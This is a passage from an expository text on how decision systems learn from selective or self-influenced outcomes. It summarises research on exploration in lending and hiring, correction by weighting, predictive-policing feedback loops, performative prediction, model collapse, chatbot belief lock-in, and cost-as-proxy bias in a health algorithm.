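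The bonus shrinks as loans accumulate. If the observed rate stays at 80%, the score falls below 0.85 after about 250 loans. At an average loss of £50 per loan, the lender would have lost about £12,500 to learn that this group is unprofitable.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, used a version of the rule for job candidates with many recorded characteristics:

score(x) = predicted chance of being hired + α √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

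Here x lists a candidate's characteristics, x̄ is the average, and the matrix V measures how much each characteristic varied among the candidates in the training data. The bonus is large for a candidate who differs from the average in ways the training data rarely covered. The number α, which Li and colleagues set to 1.96, determines how much exploration counts.

### A test on hiring records

The data came from a Fortune 500 company recruiting for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. It received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based only on the information submitted online, and the company hired about 10% of the people it interviewed.

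Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on the candidates interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Both estimated the chance that the company would hire a candidate if it interviewed them. The supervised algorithm chose the candidates with the highest estimates, while the exploring algorithm added the bonus to its estimates before choosing. The researchers then ran both on the nearly 40,000 later applications, retraining them after each round of 100. Each algorithm selected as many candidates as the recruiters had. Because the recruiters had already decided whom to interview, the algorithms could learn only from selected candidates whom the recruiters had also interviewed.

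| | Recruiters | Supervised algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share hired after interview | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

Black and Hispanic candidates made up 13% of applicants. The exploring algorithm had no diversity target, but these candidates had slightly larger bonuses on average because their characteristics were less common in the data. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the inputs, 14% of the candidates the algorithm selected were still Black or Hispanic, a higher share than the recruiters selected. Adding quotas to the supervised algorithm lowered its estimated hiring rate to about 10%. The quota applied to every round of 100 applicants, regardless of how strong the minority candidates in that round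 were.

The hiring rates in the table are estimates because the company never interviewed most of the candidates the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues addressed this problem in three ways. In one, they compared the algorithms with a model of the recruiters' preferences, using only interviewed candidates. Where the supervised algorithm and this model disagreed, the company had hired 17–20% of the candidates the algorithm chose and 5–8% of those the model chose.

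That comparison leaves out the candidates whom the recruiters screened out. To include them, Li and colleagues used inverse-propensity weighting, which gives an interviewed candidate more weight if recruiters rarely interviewed similar people. The 32% and 27% in the table come from this method. The method assumes that recruiters did not select on useful information missing from the data, which is plausible here because they never met the applicants and saw little beyond what the data recorded.

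The third approach used differences in leniency between recruiters. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters passed far more applicants than others. If strict recruiters had been using valuable hidden information, the company should have hired a larger share of the candidates they passed, but it didn't. Li and colleagues also looked at borderline candidates, who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. Among these candidates, the company was more likely to hire those with high scores from either algorithm. Those with high exploring scores were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while those with high supervised scores were less likely to be.

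Neither algorithm visibly learned during the 16 months, so the results don't show that exploration brought benefits through learning. At this company, exploration seems to have widened access, though the exploring algorithm's estimated hiring rate was slightly lower than the supervised one's. The evidence for faster learning comes from simulations. When Li and colleagues made the simulated Black applicants steadily stronger, the exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner than the supervised one. It also selected far fewer minority candidates when another simulation made them weaker.

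### Is "hired" an outcome?

A job offer, like the interview results in Cowgill's experiment, is a human judgment, so an algorithm can raise the hiring rate by predicting interviewers' tastes better. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret their results as improvement by the company's own standards. Hiring is an outcome for a recruiter deciding whom to interview, but it is another past judgment if the aim is to find people who do the job well.

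The researchers tried to check the algorithms against performance at work, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. Among workers with data, those favoured by the recruiters' model were, if anything, less likely to receive a top rating or a promotion. Workers whom the algorithms scored higher were generally more likely to receive a top rating, though the relationship was statistically significant in only some of the tests. Managers' ratings are also judgments, and the company could rate only the people it had hired, so the ratings have selective labels too. The check gives no sign that the recruiters were accepting lower hiring rates to find better workers, but the sample is too small to show that the algorithms would find better workers.

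### Estimating the missing repayments

The lender could also use weighting. Suppose its forms record whether a self-employed applicant's business is new or established, and its officers approved a larger share of the applicants with established businesses.

| | Applicants | Approved | Repaid | Weight per borrower | Weighted repayments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established business | 500 | 75 | 72 | 6.67 | 480 |
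| New business | 500 | 25 | 22 | 20 | 440 |

The unadjusted repayment rate, 94% of 100 loans, is too high because established businesses repay more often and make up three-quarters of the loans but only half of the applicants. Weighting each loan by one divided by the applicant's chance of approval gives a total of 920 repayments from 1,000 applicants, or 92%.

This correction depends on two assumptions. First, officers must not have based approvals on anything that predicts repayment but is missing from the data. If they approved the new business owners who seemed most reliable in conversation, the weighted estimate would treat the owners they refused as equally reliable. Second, every kind of applicant must have some chance of approval. If officers had refused every new business, no weight could replace the missing borrowers. Even when that chance is small but not zero, the estimate is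 sensitive to single outcomes. Each approved new business stands for 20 applicants, so one extra default lowers the overall estimate by two percentage points.

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the second assumption often fails when people make the decisions. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants accused of murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so a model's training data may never include how they would behave if released.

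Random acceptance makes both assumptions true by design. The lender could approve a random tenth of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If there were 900 of them, it would make 90 loans, and each borrower would represent ten applicants. The officers' impressions could not affect the draw, and every applicant in the group would have the same known chance of approval. If 92% of the 90 repaid, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, just small enough to place the rate for the whole group above 85%.

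The lender has to pay for this evidence and wait for the loans to come due, but the evidence also improves later learning. Wei cites work by Kilbertus and colleagues, who found that learning from data collected under a fixed cut-off can keep later policies worse than the best available one, whereas data from a policy with some randomness allow a learner to find the best one.

A lender that can't add randomness may already have some in how it assigns applications to officers. Suppose two officers each receive a random 500 of the self-employed applicants. The strict officer approves 25, and 24 repay. The lenient officer approves 75, and 70 repay. The lenient officer made 50 more loans and received 46 more repayments, so the borderline applicants repaid at 46/50, or 92%. Dobbie and colleagues used the same kind of comparison in their study of British loan examiners.

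That 92% describes borderline applicants, but both officers would have refused most applicants. Chen and colleagues show that if the borderline applicants are typical of everyone with the same form, the same ratio gives the repayment chance for that whole group. They consider the assumptions behind this result too strong and also calculate the range of error rates that is possible without them. The range can be very wide. From the lenient officer's records alone, we can conclude only that between 14% and 99% of the self-employed would repay. If that officer had approved 450 of the 500 and 414 had repaid, the range would be 83% to 93%.

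### Asking experts about unseen outcomes

People may have useful knowledge about kinds of cases whose outcomes are never observed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating experts' decisions as outcomes wherever the experts almost always agree. They tested this on records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Staff decided which calls to investigate, and the data showed whether the children in the investigated cases were placed outside the home within two years. Where a model predicted less than a 5% chance that staff would investigate, they used "no placement" as the outcome for training.

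On the real data, the method made no difference to overall performance, because staff rejected few calls that consistently. When De-Arteaga and colleagues replaced some of the labels with artificial ones so that the staff's confident rejections were correct, the method greatly improved predictions for the rejected calls. The method assumes that consistent experts are right. If nearly all the lender's officers refused new businesses out of shared prejudice, it would record those applicants as defaulters, and the repayment data would then contain the officers' bias.

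In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used individual expert estimates instead. They studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. No one could tell from the records whether 1,429 of them would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had withdrawn life support or the patient had another fatal problem, such as organ failure. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking and surviving to leave hospital if treatment had continued.

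| Neural network | Ranking score, observed patients | Probability error, observed patients | Average gap from experts, unobserved patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on observed outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy weight on expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The models make very different predictions for patients whose outcomes were never observed. The network trained only on observed outcomes gave these patients much higher chances of recovery than the experts did. Yet the models barely differ in ranking score, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen patient who recovered above one who did not. Someone who checked only this score would think the models equally good.

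The gap does not prove that this network was wrong. Shen and colleagues stress that the estimates are not true outcomes, and the experts may share beliefs with the doctors who withdrew treatment. Fitting the estimates closely also increased the probability error, which is the average squared difference between prediction and result. The heavily weighted network did worse than 0.25, the score of a model that gives every patient a 50% chance, partly because it gave very low chances to many patients who recovered.

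### Planning for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that gives each refused applicant a range of possible repayment chances, rather than a single guess, based on accepted applicants with similar forms. It then trains the model against the worst case in that range. They compared it with other methods in a simulated lending market where the model's predictions also changed applicants' credit scores. After 400 rounds of retraining, their method came closest to a model with access to every outcome. A standard correction that combines weighting with predicted outcomes failed badly, possibly because a strict cut-off gives some applicants no chance of approval.

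To calculate the ranges, the lender must know how quickly the chance of repayment can change from one kind of applicant to another. A lender with a strict cut-off cannot learn this from accepted cases alone. Valdrighi and colleagues assumed the correct value in their main experiments and, in another, estimated it from a small group of randomly accepted applicants. Their alternative to exploration may therefore still require some exploration, such as accepting a few applicants at random.

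Researchers can sometimes improve an algorithm without knowing the missing outcomes. Liu and colleagues judge an algorithm by its accuracy for each of two groups and by its fairness, measured by how similar the groups' approval rates are. Their method checks whether any possible set of missing outcomes could justify the current algorithm as a reasonable compromise between these goals. If none could, it builds a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They have not yet applied the method to real data.

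### Who pays for exploration

The lender may accept a default for the information it provides, but the borrower is left with a debt and a damaged credit record. If 75% of the 90 randomly approved applicants repaid, about 22 would default. Wei notes that the reward for a decision can include the borrower's gains and losses as well as the lender's. If defaults are especially harmful to borrowers, counting that harm raises the break-even rate and reduces how much exploration is worthwhile.

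Refusing to explore also harms people, although the records do not show it. If 92% of the 900 refused applicants would have repaid, the lender turned away 828 people who could have managed a loan. Valdrighi and colleagues leave to future work the question of how much using worse models to gather data harms society.

The balance depends on the decision. An exploratory interview takes some of a company's staff time and gives the candidate a chance at a job. A court that released defendants at random could expose other people to crimes, and those people would have no say in the experiment. After a cardiac arrest, a hospital can learn who would recover only by continuing life support, possibly against the family's wishes, so it cannot treat this as a routine experiment.

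A lender can limit the risk of exploratory loans by making them small or by choosing applicants just below its usual cut-off. But small loans may not show how people would handle larger ones, and borrowers near the cut-off reveal little about applicants far below it.

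## Outcomes that the system itself influences

A lender that saw every applicant's repayment record could still draw the wrong conclusions, because its own decisions can change whether people repay. This is one form of feedback loop, a process in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from.

A system's outputs can affect the data it learns from in three ways. They can determine where people collect data, as when police record more crime in the districts a program sends them to. They can change the outcome, as when a high interest rate pushes a borrower into default. They can become training data, as when a language model's text ends up on the web pages that developers collect for the next model.

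### How patrols can confirm a map of crime

A predictive policing program uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. Residents report some of these crimes, and patrols discover others. Patrols can only discover crimes in the places they visit, so the program partly determines its own data.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn of red and black balls. A town has one officer and two districts, A and B. Red balls stand for recorded incidents in A and black balls for recorded incidents in B. In the simplest version, the records contain only discovered incidents, and each day has three steps:

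1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the district of that colour.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls is both the program's estimate of A's share of the crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day. The aim is to give each district a share of patrols equal to its share of crime.

Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because police used to patrol A more. The officer goes to A on 60% of days, so on average 60% of new balls are red and the imbalance persists. In any one run, the red share drifts at first and then settles, usually within ten points of 60%. Reversing the starting numbers would reverse the result. By the changed-history test, this is status-quo bias, even though every ball added represents a real crime.

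Unequal crime rates cause a different error. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. Proportional policing would send about 48% of patrols to A, but in the urn model, A's share eventually falls to zero. If patrols start out evenly divided, 47.6% of the new balls are red, which lowers A's share of patrols. Once that share reaches 47.6%, only 45.2% of the new balls are red, so it keeps falling.

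Reaching the theoretical end point can take a very long time. By a rough calculation from an even start, B's share would reach 60% only when B had about 86 times as many balls as it started with. With rates this similar, the old records would matter more in practice than the end point.

Larger differences between districts have faster effects. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with data on Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier simulation. The district with the most past records had an estimated 3.69 drug-use incidents a day, and the district with the second most had 2.82, so the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Within 1,000 simulated days, it was receiving nearly all of them.

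Reports from residents reduce the error because people also report crimes in districts that the police did not visit. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives the first district a share of about 60%, close to the correct 56.7%. The reports remove most of the error, but Ensign and colleagues stress that some remains. This result assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere and that patrols do not affect what they report. Ensign and colleagues doubt the first assumption and note that the second is strong.

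### Discarding records to correct them

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some of the discovered incidents, including a larger share of those from heavily patrolled districts. Suppose the two districts have equal crime, and 90 of 100 patrols go to A. If one patrol in ten finds a crime, the police record nine incidents in A and one in B. The program then has a 10% chance of keeping each record from A and a 90% chance of keeping each record from B. On average it keeps 0.9 records from each district, which matches their equal crime.

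In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding a new ball only if the two colours differ. If x is the share of red balls and the crime rates are λ_A and λ_B, the chances of adding a ball are

red: x × λ_A × (1 − x)

black: (1 − x) × λ_B × x

The factor x(1 − x) appears in both, so the urn gains red and black balls in the ratio of the crime rates, regardless of how the police divide their patrols. The method is closely related to the inverse-propensity weighting that Li and colleagues used on hiring records, and it also fails if the police never visit some district. Residents' reports do not need this correction, because patrols do not determine them.

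Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial policing program, by filtering the data it received. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the unmodified program's predictions fluctuated widely and did not settle at the correct ratio. With the filter, the predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio.

The filter can recover only the rate at which patrols discover crime. If most drug use in A happens indoors and most drug use in B happens on the street, a patrol will miss more of it in A, and the corrected records will still understate A's share.

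### Predictions that cause what they predict

In the urn model, patrols affect what the police record but not how much crime occurs. A lender's prediction can affect the outcome itself, through the interest rate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

Suppose that, for one group of borrowers,

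default rate = 0.2 + 0.5 × predicted default rate

Before the lender uses a model, 20% of the group default, so the first model predicts 20%. The lender raises the interest rate to match, and 30% default. It then retrains the model on the new records:

| Model | Predicted default rate | Default rate once in use |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 30% |
| Second | 30% | 35% |
| Third | 35% | 37.5% |
| After many rounds | 40% | 40% |

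Each round halves the remaining distance to 40%, where the prediction matches the outcome. A check against the latest records would then show the model to be perfectly accurate, even though the group's default rate has doubled since the lender started using it.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for such a model. Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the cases that result from using it, and ℓ(z; θ) for its penalty on a case z. The performative risk is the model's average penalty on the cases it gives rise to:

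PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model evaluated on the data that it would itself produce. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model produced, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged.

The 40% prediction is stable but not optimal. If the penalty is the squared error and p is the predicted rate, the performative risk in this example is 0.20 + 0.1p, which is lowest when p is zero. A prediction of zero is inaccurate, because 20% of the group still default, but an outcome that happens 20% of the time is easier to predict than one that happens 40% of the time. The risk is 0.20 at the optimum and 0.24 at the stable point. Retraining would immediately replace the optimal model, because the records collected under it would show a 20% default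 rate.

Here the optimal model also leads to fewer defaults, but that is a coincidence. Performative risk measures prediction error, so a model can lower it by making people more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin whose chance of heads rises with the model's prediction. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads for one type of coin and is exactly right. The optimal model predicts 83%, which raises the true chance to 77%. This prediction is too high, but the more lopsided coin is easier to predict. If heads meant default, the optimal model would cause more defaults among borrowers of this type than the stable model.

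Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the penalty function has a suitable shape. Under similar conditions, the stable model is also close to the optimal one, although the distance can grow with the strength of the model's influence. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) warns that stable models can be far from optimal, and develops methods that minimise performative risk directly. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a stable model is not necessarily optimal in general, and an optimal model is not necessarily stable.

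### When the starting point decides

In the lending example, past practice has no lasting effect. A lender that first predicted an 80% default rate would observe 60%, then 50%, and would also end up at 40%. The changed-history test would show no bias, because the error comes from the feedback loop rather than the history.

Suppose instead that the lender has only two interest rates. It charges the low one if the predicted default rate is below 30% and the high one otherwise. In this group, 20% default at the low interest rate and 40% at the high one. If officers have always charged the group the high rate, the model learns to predict that 40% will default, and the lender keeps charging the high rate. If officers had always charged the low rate, the model would have learned to predict 20%, and the lender would have kept charging the low rate.

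This lender shows status-quo bias even though its outcome records are complete and accurate. The convergence proof does not apply, because a tiny change in the prediction near the 30% cut-off has a large effect on the outcome. Further retraining would only confirm whichever rate the lender already charges. The lender could find the alternative by offering the low rate to a random tenth of the group and comparing the results.

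The proof also assumes that the lender observes an outcome for every applicant, so it does not cover retraining on accepted cases alone, which Valdrighi and colleagues studied.

### Models that learn from model output

Language models now write some of the text that later models learn from. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied what happens when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output. They call the resulting decline model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

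Chance alone can make a word disappear when models learn from text written by earlier models. Suppose a word makes up one in every 10,000 words of human text, and a model that imitates this text perfectly writes 10,000 words to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that the word never appears. If it doesn't, a successor that perfectly imitates those 10,000 words will never use it, and neither will any later generation. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculate that the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

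Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Performance on real text declined when they kept none of the original data, but only slightly when they included a random 10% of it in each generation.

Their mathematical argument that collapse is inevitable applies only to the first of these cases. It assumes that each generation learns only from the newest model's output, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) clarified in *Author Correction*.

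### Replacing old data or adding to it

Developers usually keep their human-written text when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared training on model-written text alone with training on it together with the earlier data. They trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories, then had each model write an equally large collection for training the next model from scratch. The error on test stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to them.

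The growing dataset explains only part of the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also replaced the data with larger and larger sets of stories written only by models, and performance still declined, though more slowly.

A simple mathematical model shows why. In the model, the first round of fitting adds one unit of error. If each dataset replaces the last, every round adds another unit, so the error reaches 100 units after 100 rounds. If the data accumulate, round i adds only about 1/i² units, because each new dataset is a smaller part of the whole. The total error, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds 1.65 units.

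Adding data kept the error roughly constant in a model that generates the shapes of molecules. But in a model that generates faces, the error still rose slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

Papers from 2026 generally agree that models need some real data, but disagree on how much protection it gives. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that replacing all real data with synthetic data leads to collapse, and argues that keeping even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments as showing that only loops with a sufficient share of human data avoid collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of model-written data can cause collapse. In a simplified setting, *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds that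 training on a mixture of real and synthetic data leaves a minimum error that more data cannot reduce, although two-stage training avoids this.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers mean different things by "collapse". For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a model avoids collapse if its error stops growing. An error that stays at 10% forever meets that standard, but it counts as collapse for a researcher who expects more data to bring the error down. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, a graph showed the error doubling over five generations and then levelling off. One group called this collapse, and another took it as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

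Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all the earlier data, but that the loss of rare material is a real threat. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) notes that large-scale evidence from practical training remains limited, and its own experiments cover a single round. The language models in the accumulation experiments had at most 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) says that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of models learning from one another, as they may do when they train on text from the web.

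A loop can also strengthen a familiar habit without any collapse. Suppose 700 of 1,000 human-written programs use one library and 300 use its rival. A model running at a low temperature writes 1,000 more, all using the popular library. If developers keep all 2,000 programs, the popular library's share rises from 70% to 85%, and after another such round it reaches 90%. The 300 programs that use the rival are still in the data, but their share shrinks. Adding more human programs would slow this shift but would not give the model information about which library works better.

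### The lock-in hypothesis

Feedback can also pass through people's beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a loop in which a language model learns beliefs from its users and repeats them, the users become more confident, and the next version learns from the more confident users. The paper defines "lock-in" as a state in which some beliefs become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. The hypothesis is that this loop will eventually lead a population to false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

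They illustrate it with a group of N agents, one language model and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate an unknown number. At each step, the users take a new, noisy measurement and combine their own measurements with the model's latest estimate. The model combines the users' estimates. Each estimate has a precision, which expresses the agent's confidence, and more precise estimates get more weight.

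A table called the trust matrix, W, sets how much the agents rely on each other. The entry in row i and column j is the factor by which agent i multiplies agent j's stated precision. An entry of 0 means that i ignores j, and an entry of 1 means that i accepts j's confidence at face value. The users don't talk to each other, so only two values matter: λ₁, the weight the model gives to each user, and λ₂, the weight each user gives to the model. Confidence changes according to

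q(t + 1) = p(t + 1) + W q(t)

where p lists the precision that comes from the agents' own measurements and q lists the precision of their combined beliefs.

Suppose the model holds one unit of confidence. Each of the N − 1 users adopts λ₂ of it, and the model adds up the users' contributions, weighting each by λ₁. After one trip around this loop, the original unit becomes (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If this number is below 1, the old evidence fades and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, old evidence multiplies with every trip while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so early errors come to dominate. Qiu and colleagues prove that the chance of converging on the truth is then zero. With 100 users and equal weights, the threshold is λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1. If both weights were 0.2, the weight of old evidence would quadruple with each trip.

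### Double counting and missing checks

The proof requires people to count the same evidence twice. If a user tells a chatbot that a bridge is 300 metres long and the chatbot later repeats the figure, the user may treat it as independent confirmation. An agent that could subtract its own earlier contribution would not make this mistake. Qiu and colleagues argue that real users often see chatbots as objective third parties, and that developers treat users' feedback as though earlier versions of the chatbot had not influenced it. That makes some double counting plausible, but lock-in requires enough of it to push the loop above the threshold.

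Whether a chatbot exceeds the threshold for lock-in depends on how the language model combines its users' opinions, not only on how many users it has. Qiu and colleagues call the threshold a relatively weak condition, because with many users even small weights exceed it. This assumes that the weight on each user stays the same as the group grows. If the model instead averaged the opinions of 100 users, giving each a weight of 1/100, (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require users to trust the model's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues accept that people reduce their trust as a group gets larger, and note that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends.

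The simulated users also never check the language model's reliability. Suppose the true value is 10, and 1,000 of a user's own measurements average 10, but the language model reports 14 with very high confidence. A real person might start to doubt the language model. The simulated user moves almost all the way to 14, because the weight λ₂ stays the same when the language model is wrong. Qiu and colleagues mention that fact-checking, and abilities that language models acquire from sources other than people, work against lock-in, but they leave open how these interact with the loop. The lock-in hypothesis is more plausible for questions of value, where no measurement can be compared with the language model's answer, but on such questions it is also harder to say that a belief is false.

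### Simulated users and real chats

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an authority that read all the opinions and announced a combined view. The simulated people then revised their opinions according to how much they had been instructed to trust the authority. On all four topics, which included population decline and campaign finance, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. On one topic, they began around the middle of a scale from 0 to 1 and finished near 0.9.

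These results show that the loop can produce agreement under favourable conditions. The instructions presented the authority as an expert, and the group received no new evidence during the debate. Since one model played every part, its leanings may have drawn the group towards the same view. Qiu and colleagues describe the simulations as simplified and want future versions to include new empirical evidence.

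For evidence from real users, they analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured how widely the concepts were spread across it. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Both trends were statistically significant. When Qiu and colleagues included all concepts, diversity fell for both models. They suggest that the increases may come from users learning to use chatbots for a wider range of purposes.

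They also checked whether the trend changed when a new version of a model replaced an old one. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three replacements they could study, though one of these results was sensitive to the choice of measure. They then followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for who those users were and when they wrote. All six measures of diversity showed a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

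A sudden change when a chatbot is updated is more informative than a gradual trend, because most other influences change smoothly. But a new version could change what people use the chatbot for without changing what they believe. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence early-stage. They recommend randomised experiments, which companies that run chatbots are well placed to carry out. The study also tests only one part of the hypothesis, because it measures the variety of concepts, not whether beliefs are true or hard to change.

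### Mixed evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts a person sees, are an older test case for whether such loops narrow people's views. They learn from what users click on, and their suggestions influence the next clicks. In an echo chamber, a system keeps recommending content that fits a single view the user finds agreeable, and the user's opinions harden.

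In their review of this research, Qiu and colleagues cite randomised trials, observational studies and simulations that found such effects, as well as studies that reported the opposite. They include a 2024 study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues in both groups. Systematic reviews have not reached a definite conclusion.

Results for recommender systems may not carry over to chatbots. A recommender adapts to each user, so it might push people apart. Developers mostly train a language model on the combined preferences of all its users, which might make users more alike. Adapting chatbots to individuals would not necessarily help. Qiu and colleagues expect this to replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, and in their model lock-in can occur with any number of users.

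## Which feedback corrects a learner: validity, accuracy and quantity

A learner that sees an outcome for every case and influences none of them can still learn the wrong thing if the outcomes are recorded with a bias. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how often patients recover fully from an operation. The true rate is 50%, but surgeons record their own patients' recoveries and are slightly generous, so in the long run the records show 55%. A model that learns from these records will overestimate the rate by about 5 percentage points, and chance will add some further error.

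### What more cases can fix

Averaging more of the loan officer's ratings removed the noise but kept the bias. The same is true of outcome records, as a standard formula shows:

mean squared error = bias² + variance/n

Here n is the number of independent cases, and the variance is the square of a single case's standard deviation. A result that occurs about half the time has a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points, so its variance is about 2,500. With 100 cases, the mean squared error is 25 + 25 = 50, so the typical error, its square root, is about 7.1 points. With 10,000 cases, the typical error is still about 5.0 points.

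| Cases | Typical error with a 5-point bias | Typical error with no bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 5.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 5.0 points | 0.5 points |

Replacing judgments with outcomes helps only if the outcomes are less biased. If independent doctors examined 100 randomly chosen patients from the hospital, their findings would be about as useful as 10,000 of the surgeons' records.

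Random errors in the records make the useful signal harder to detect. More cases can compensate for that, but they don't reduce the bias that comes from using an outcome that measures the wrong thing.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for the aim. American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses, and many use an algorithm to choose who gets this help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used algorithm of this kind, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

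The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm's training label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year. The algorithm predicted this cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with a median score, the average cost was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

But at the same score, Black patients were sicker. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had worse test results for diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated an algorithm without this gap, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

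The gap arose because health systems spent less on Black patients. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, a Black patient cost $1,801 less per year on average. Cost is a real outcome, but it partly reflects how much care people managed to get, so patients who had received too little care looked as though they needed little. If health systems had spent equally on equally ill people, the same training method would have ranked Black patients higher. The algorithm therefore had status-quo bias even though it did not copy anybody's decisions or use race as an input.

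The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients in this dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With millions of patients, chance contributes very little to such a gap. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the patients, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

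Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three algorithms on the hospital's data. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm ranked highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
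| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three algorithms found expensive and ill patients reasonably well, so an ordinary accuracy test would do little to reveal that the choice of label nearly doubles the share of Black patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional validity check, because it is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use.

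There was some justification for using cost. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programme existed partly to save money, and note that the whole industry used similar labels. Their alternative also has a weakness, because a chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. People with poor access to care may therefore still look healthier than they are.

Doctors could override the algorithm, but they corrected only a small part of its bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme. They would have made up 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been enrolled at random, and 26.9% if the patients with the worst predicted health in each score band had been chosen.

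### Approval as a reward

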